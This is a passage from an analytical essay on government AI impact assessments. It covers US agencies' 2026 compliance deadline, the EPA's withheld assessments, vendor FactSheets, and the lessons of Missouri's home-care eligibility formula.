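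### The April 2026 deadline

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with the agencies' inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| What happened | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported that they had complied | Labor, for its one high-impact system; Veterans Affairs, for 90 deployed systems |
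| Left some safeguards incomplete or undescribed | NASA, State, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Changed a label to "not high-impact" | Energy, for two Microsoft Copilot products; EPA, for a records system |
| Retired a system or moved it back to pre-deployment | Veterans Affairs, for four systems; State, for one |
| Identified no high-impact AI | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
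| Posted no update and did not reply | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security |

A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact system had the proper guardrails. But according to NASA's inventory, nobody had completed the independent review, and staff were still working out how to monitor the system. The EPA's only deployed high-impact system had not met all the requirements either.

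Homeland Security's silence matters more than most because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and compare their faces with a database. A partial government shutdown had disrupted the department for more than 50 days, but agencies had known the deadline for a year and many of the requirements for two years.

The deadline probably had some effect. An agency may drop a marginal tool rather than assess it, and a Labor Department spokesperson said the department had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. However, none of the agencies' replies described a harm that an assessment had found or a change that an assessor had required. The inventories show only whether an agency filled in a form, so readers would need the assessments themselves to see what it learned.

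### Assessments that outsiders can't check

The EPA has refused to release its AI impact assessments. In March 2026, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and the Free Information Group asked the agency for records about its use of AI in assessing chemicals. The agency found its AI inventory and its "final impact assessments" for high-impact tools, but withheld the assessments. It said it had no records in 13 other categories the groups had asked about. The groups appealed in September, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

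The agency withheld the assessment under an exemption that protects internal advice so that officials can speak frankly before a decision. The exemption has some merit, because an assessor who expects the assessment to be published may leave out the worst risks. But it is harder to justify once the agency has finished the assessment and started using the tool. The agency could black out the assessor's opinions and release the test results. Outsiders currently can't tell whether the assessment was thorough.

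Agencies that buy their software also depend on what vendors tell them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks vendors to complete a "FactSheet" of 23 open-ended questions about their product. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Sixteen FactSheets got the top score for explaining the product's purpose and limits, but 22 got the lowest score for describing its training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

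Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Others gave a number that an agency couldn't interpret, such as 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing". Some vendors answered the question about performance by saying how much time their product would save.

The vendors had little reason to say more. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable list, and one vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Publication helped a lot in Missouri, but here it seems to have made the documents more like advertisements. Kuehnert and colleagues think FactSheets are still useful for starting a conversation, and one privacy specialist said a vendor that trusted the city gave franker answers. An agency that wants evidence could give the vendor some of its own past cases and check the results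 itself.

Canada publishes its assessments, but it is hard to say how many are missing. In April 2024 Joanna Redden, who also led the study of paused and cancelled systems, released a list of about 300 automated tools, most of them federal. The government's public collection held 18 impact assessments at the time. Many of the tools made no decisions about people or predated the directive, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how often departments broke the rules. Counting the breaches would require knowing which tools the directive covered and when each one went into use.

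The Ada Lovelace Institute, which in 2020 had found no published case study of Canada's system, designed its own process for England's health service and described it in *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* (2022). The health service was planning a national collection of medical scans that companies could use to develop AI. A company that wanted the scans would first write down the harms its product might cause, then discuss them at a workshop with patients and other members of the public. A committee would consider the assessment when deciding whether to grant access, and the health service would publish it.

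This design lets reviewers withhold data that the developer needs, a power most other reviewers lack. But the institute's report describes how to run a trial and contains no results, so it can't show whether a workshop would change a product or a committee would reject one.

### When assessment suits the assessor

The law professor Andrew Selbst argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that organisations interpret a duty to assess in whatever way suits their existing aims. This would help explain vague FactSheets and convenient labels. He was writing mainly about companies, which want to make money and avoid being sued. A company that carefully documents a serious risk creates evidence that a future claimant could use, so its lawyers have reason to keep the document bland.

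Agencies have similar motives when they have promised savings or face a deadline. The Department of Energy's new label for Copilot fits Selbst's account, though the label may also be correct, because Copilot is a general office tool.

Selbst nevertheless supports impact assessments. He wants them to make developers think about harm early, though he expects many developers to do this badly at first. He also wants assessments to leave a record that shows legislators and researchers how developers make decisions, and even a half-hearted assessment can add to that record. This is a good reply to his own criticism if people outside the organisation can read the record, but it doesn't help with the EPA's assessments.

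In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out that assessors define the "impacts" they measure, and that these may differ greatly from the harm people suffer. Whoever defines the impacts therefore has a large say in what the organisation must answer for.

In Missouri the argument was mostly about the share of people who would lose eligibility. That figure doesn't show how many of them would fall, go to hospital or have to move into a nursing home. A formula that cut off 5 per cent of clients could do more damage than one that cut off 10 per cent, if the 5 per cent couldn't eat or wash without help.

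In Missouri, a crude figure was enough to stop the worst draft, but the department could have done better at little cost. During the three years of double scoring, it could have randomly chosen 200 people who passed only the old test and sent nurses to ask what each would do without care. Home-care clients could have helped write the questions.

### Should some systems be refused outright?

Osman and colleagues think that arguing about a formula's accuracy concedes too much. They say there are no "good" automated tools for deciding who gets home care, because the tools exist to ration it. The federal government requires states to limit most of this care to people who would otherwise need an institution, but lets each state decide what that means, so the same person can qualify in one state and not in another. A formula makes the state's political choice look like a measurement, and people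 who might have campaigned for more funding end up disputing how points are scored.

Their best evidence comes from minutes of meetings in Nebraska, where consultants were helping the state design its formula. The consultants noticed that Nebraska would accept a larger share of applicants than five other states, and told officials they could decide whether to "tighten it up". An official declined, being more worried about wrongly refusing people than about wrongly accepting them. The state could have used the consultants' tests equally well for either policy.

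On this view, Missouri's review benefited the department by helping officials find a level of cuts the public would tolerate and giving them a more respectable formula for making those cuts. In a training session, the state advised care providers to "put a positive spin on ineligibility" when they told clients.

This criticism is serious, and Robodebt shows that a weak review can protect a bad scheme. But the repair mattered greatly to the people who would have lost care under the first draft. At the programme's 2024 size, the gap between 66 per cent and 11 per cent is about 37,000 people. Osman and colleagues accept that such repairs are often necessary to reduce harm, and want campaigners to pursue them alongside universal home care.

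Dropping the formula wouldn't end rationing either. Brant Fries, who designed the algorithm that Arkansas used, told The Guardian that it divides the available money as fairly as possible but doesn't assess whether there is enough. Nurses working with the same budget would also have to turn people away, and might be less consistent.

The case for refusing a system is stronger when its purpose is the problem. Better data would not have answered Tolley's objection to the study of newborns, and people who oppose predictive policing altogether would not accept a more accurate version. A review can accommodate these objections only if "don't build it" is a possible result from the start. Officials who ask the public to comment on a finished formula have usually ruled that out already.

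### What delay cost in Missouri

Other critics think that reviews take too long, and they have a good example in Missouri. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services argued that its 38-year-old criteria no longer reflected modern medicine or an ageing population. People who qualified only under the new formula later joined at about 220 a month, which suggests that the department was at least partly right. If the rate had been the same in the three years after the first draft, nearly 8,000 people would have gone without care while the state revised its formula.

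The review caused only part of this delay. The state also had to write new regulations and, later, meet federal conditions on pandemic funding. Launching the 2018 draft on time would have removed far more people than it helped.

Double scoring largely removed the conflict between speed and safety. People who did better under the new formula got their care at once, and people who did worse kept their existing care for another three years. The state paid for both groups, so this was not cheap. Similarly, a benefits office could let new software approve claims straight away but not refuse any, and a fraud team could use a model to close investigations before using it to open them.

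### What went with a changed decision

In Missouri and Amsterdam, officials changed their plans after someone tested the system on real cases. Washington's critics had no such test. The results also have to reach someone who is prepared to act on them. Australian officials had this kind of evidence before they launched Robodebt and went ahead anyway.

In New Zealand and Amsterdam, an elected politician could end the project. Missouri's reviewers had no such power, and the department listened to them partly because the draft did something the department had never intended. If the draft had cut 10 per cent of clients, the same audit might have changed very little. Reviewers who can't refuse a system can probably correct an agency's mistakes more easily than they can change its aims.

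It is less clear how much the reviewer's independence matters. Outsiders exposed the problem in Missouri, but Amsterdam tested its own model and accepted the bad result. The city had spent years trying to show that it could build a fair system, so its staff had reason to take a failed fairness test seriously. An agency that mainly wanted savings might have stopped testing once the model did well on old cases.

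In Missouri, publication let outsiders run a test, which they could not have done without the assessments that patients and their nurses supplied. But the FactSheets show that publishing a vendor's description achieves little. Amsterdam went ahead with its pilot despite the advisory council's objections. On this evidence, I would put the most weight on a test with real cases and a decision-maker who is free to reject the system.

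That ranking rests on three cases, which, like the withdrawn systems, became known because something newsworthy happened. None has a comparison group. Governments that publish a draft formula or run an honest pilot may also be more willing than others to change their minds, whatever the review finds. A government preparing many systems could learn much more by choosing some at random for an outside test, then comparing how many systems in each group it later had to correct or withdraw.
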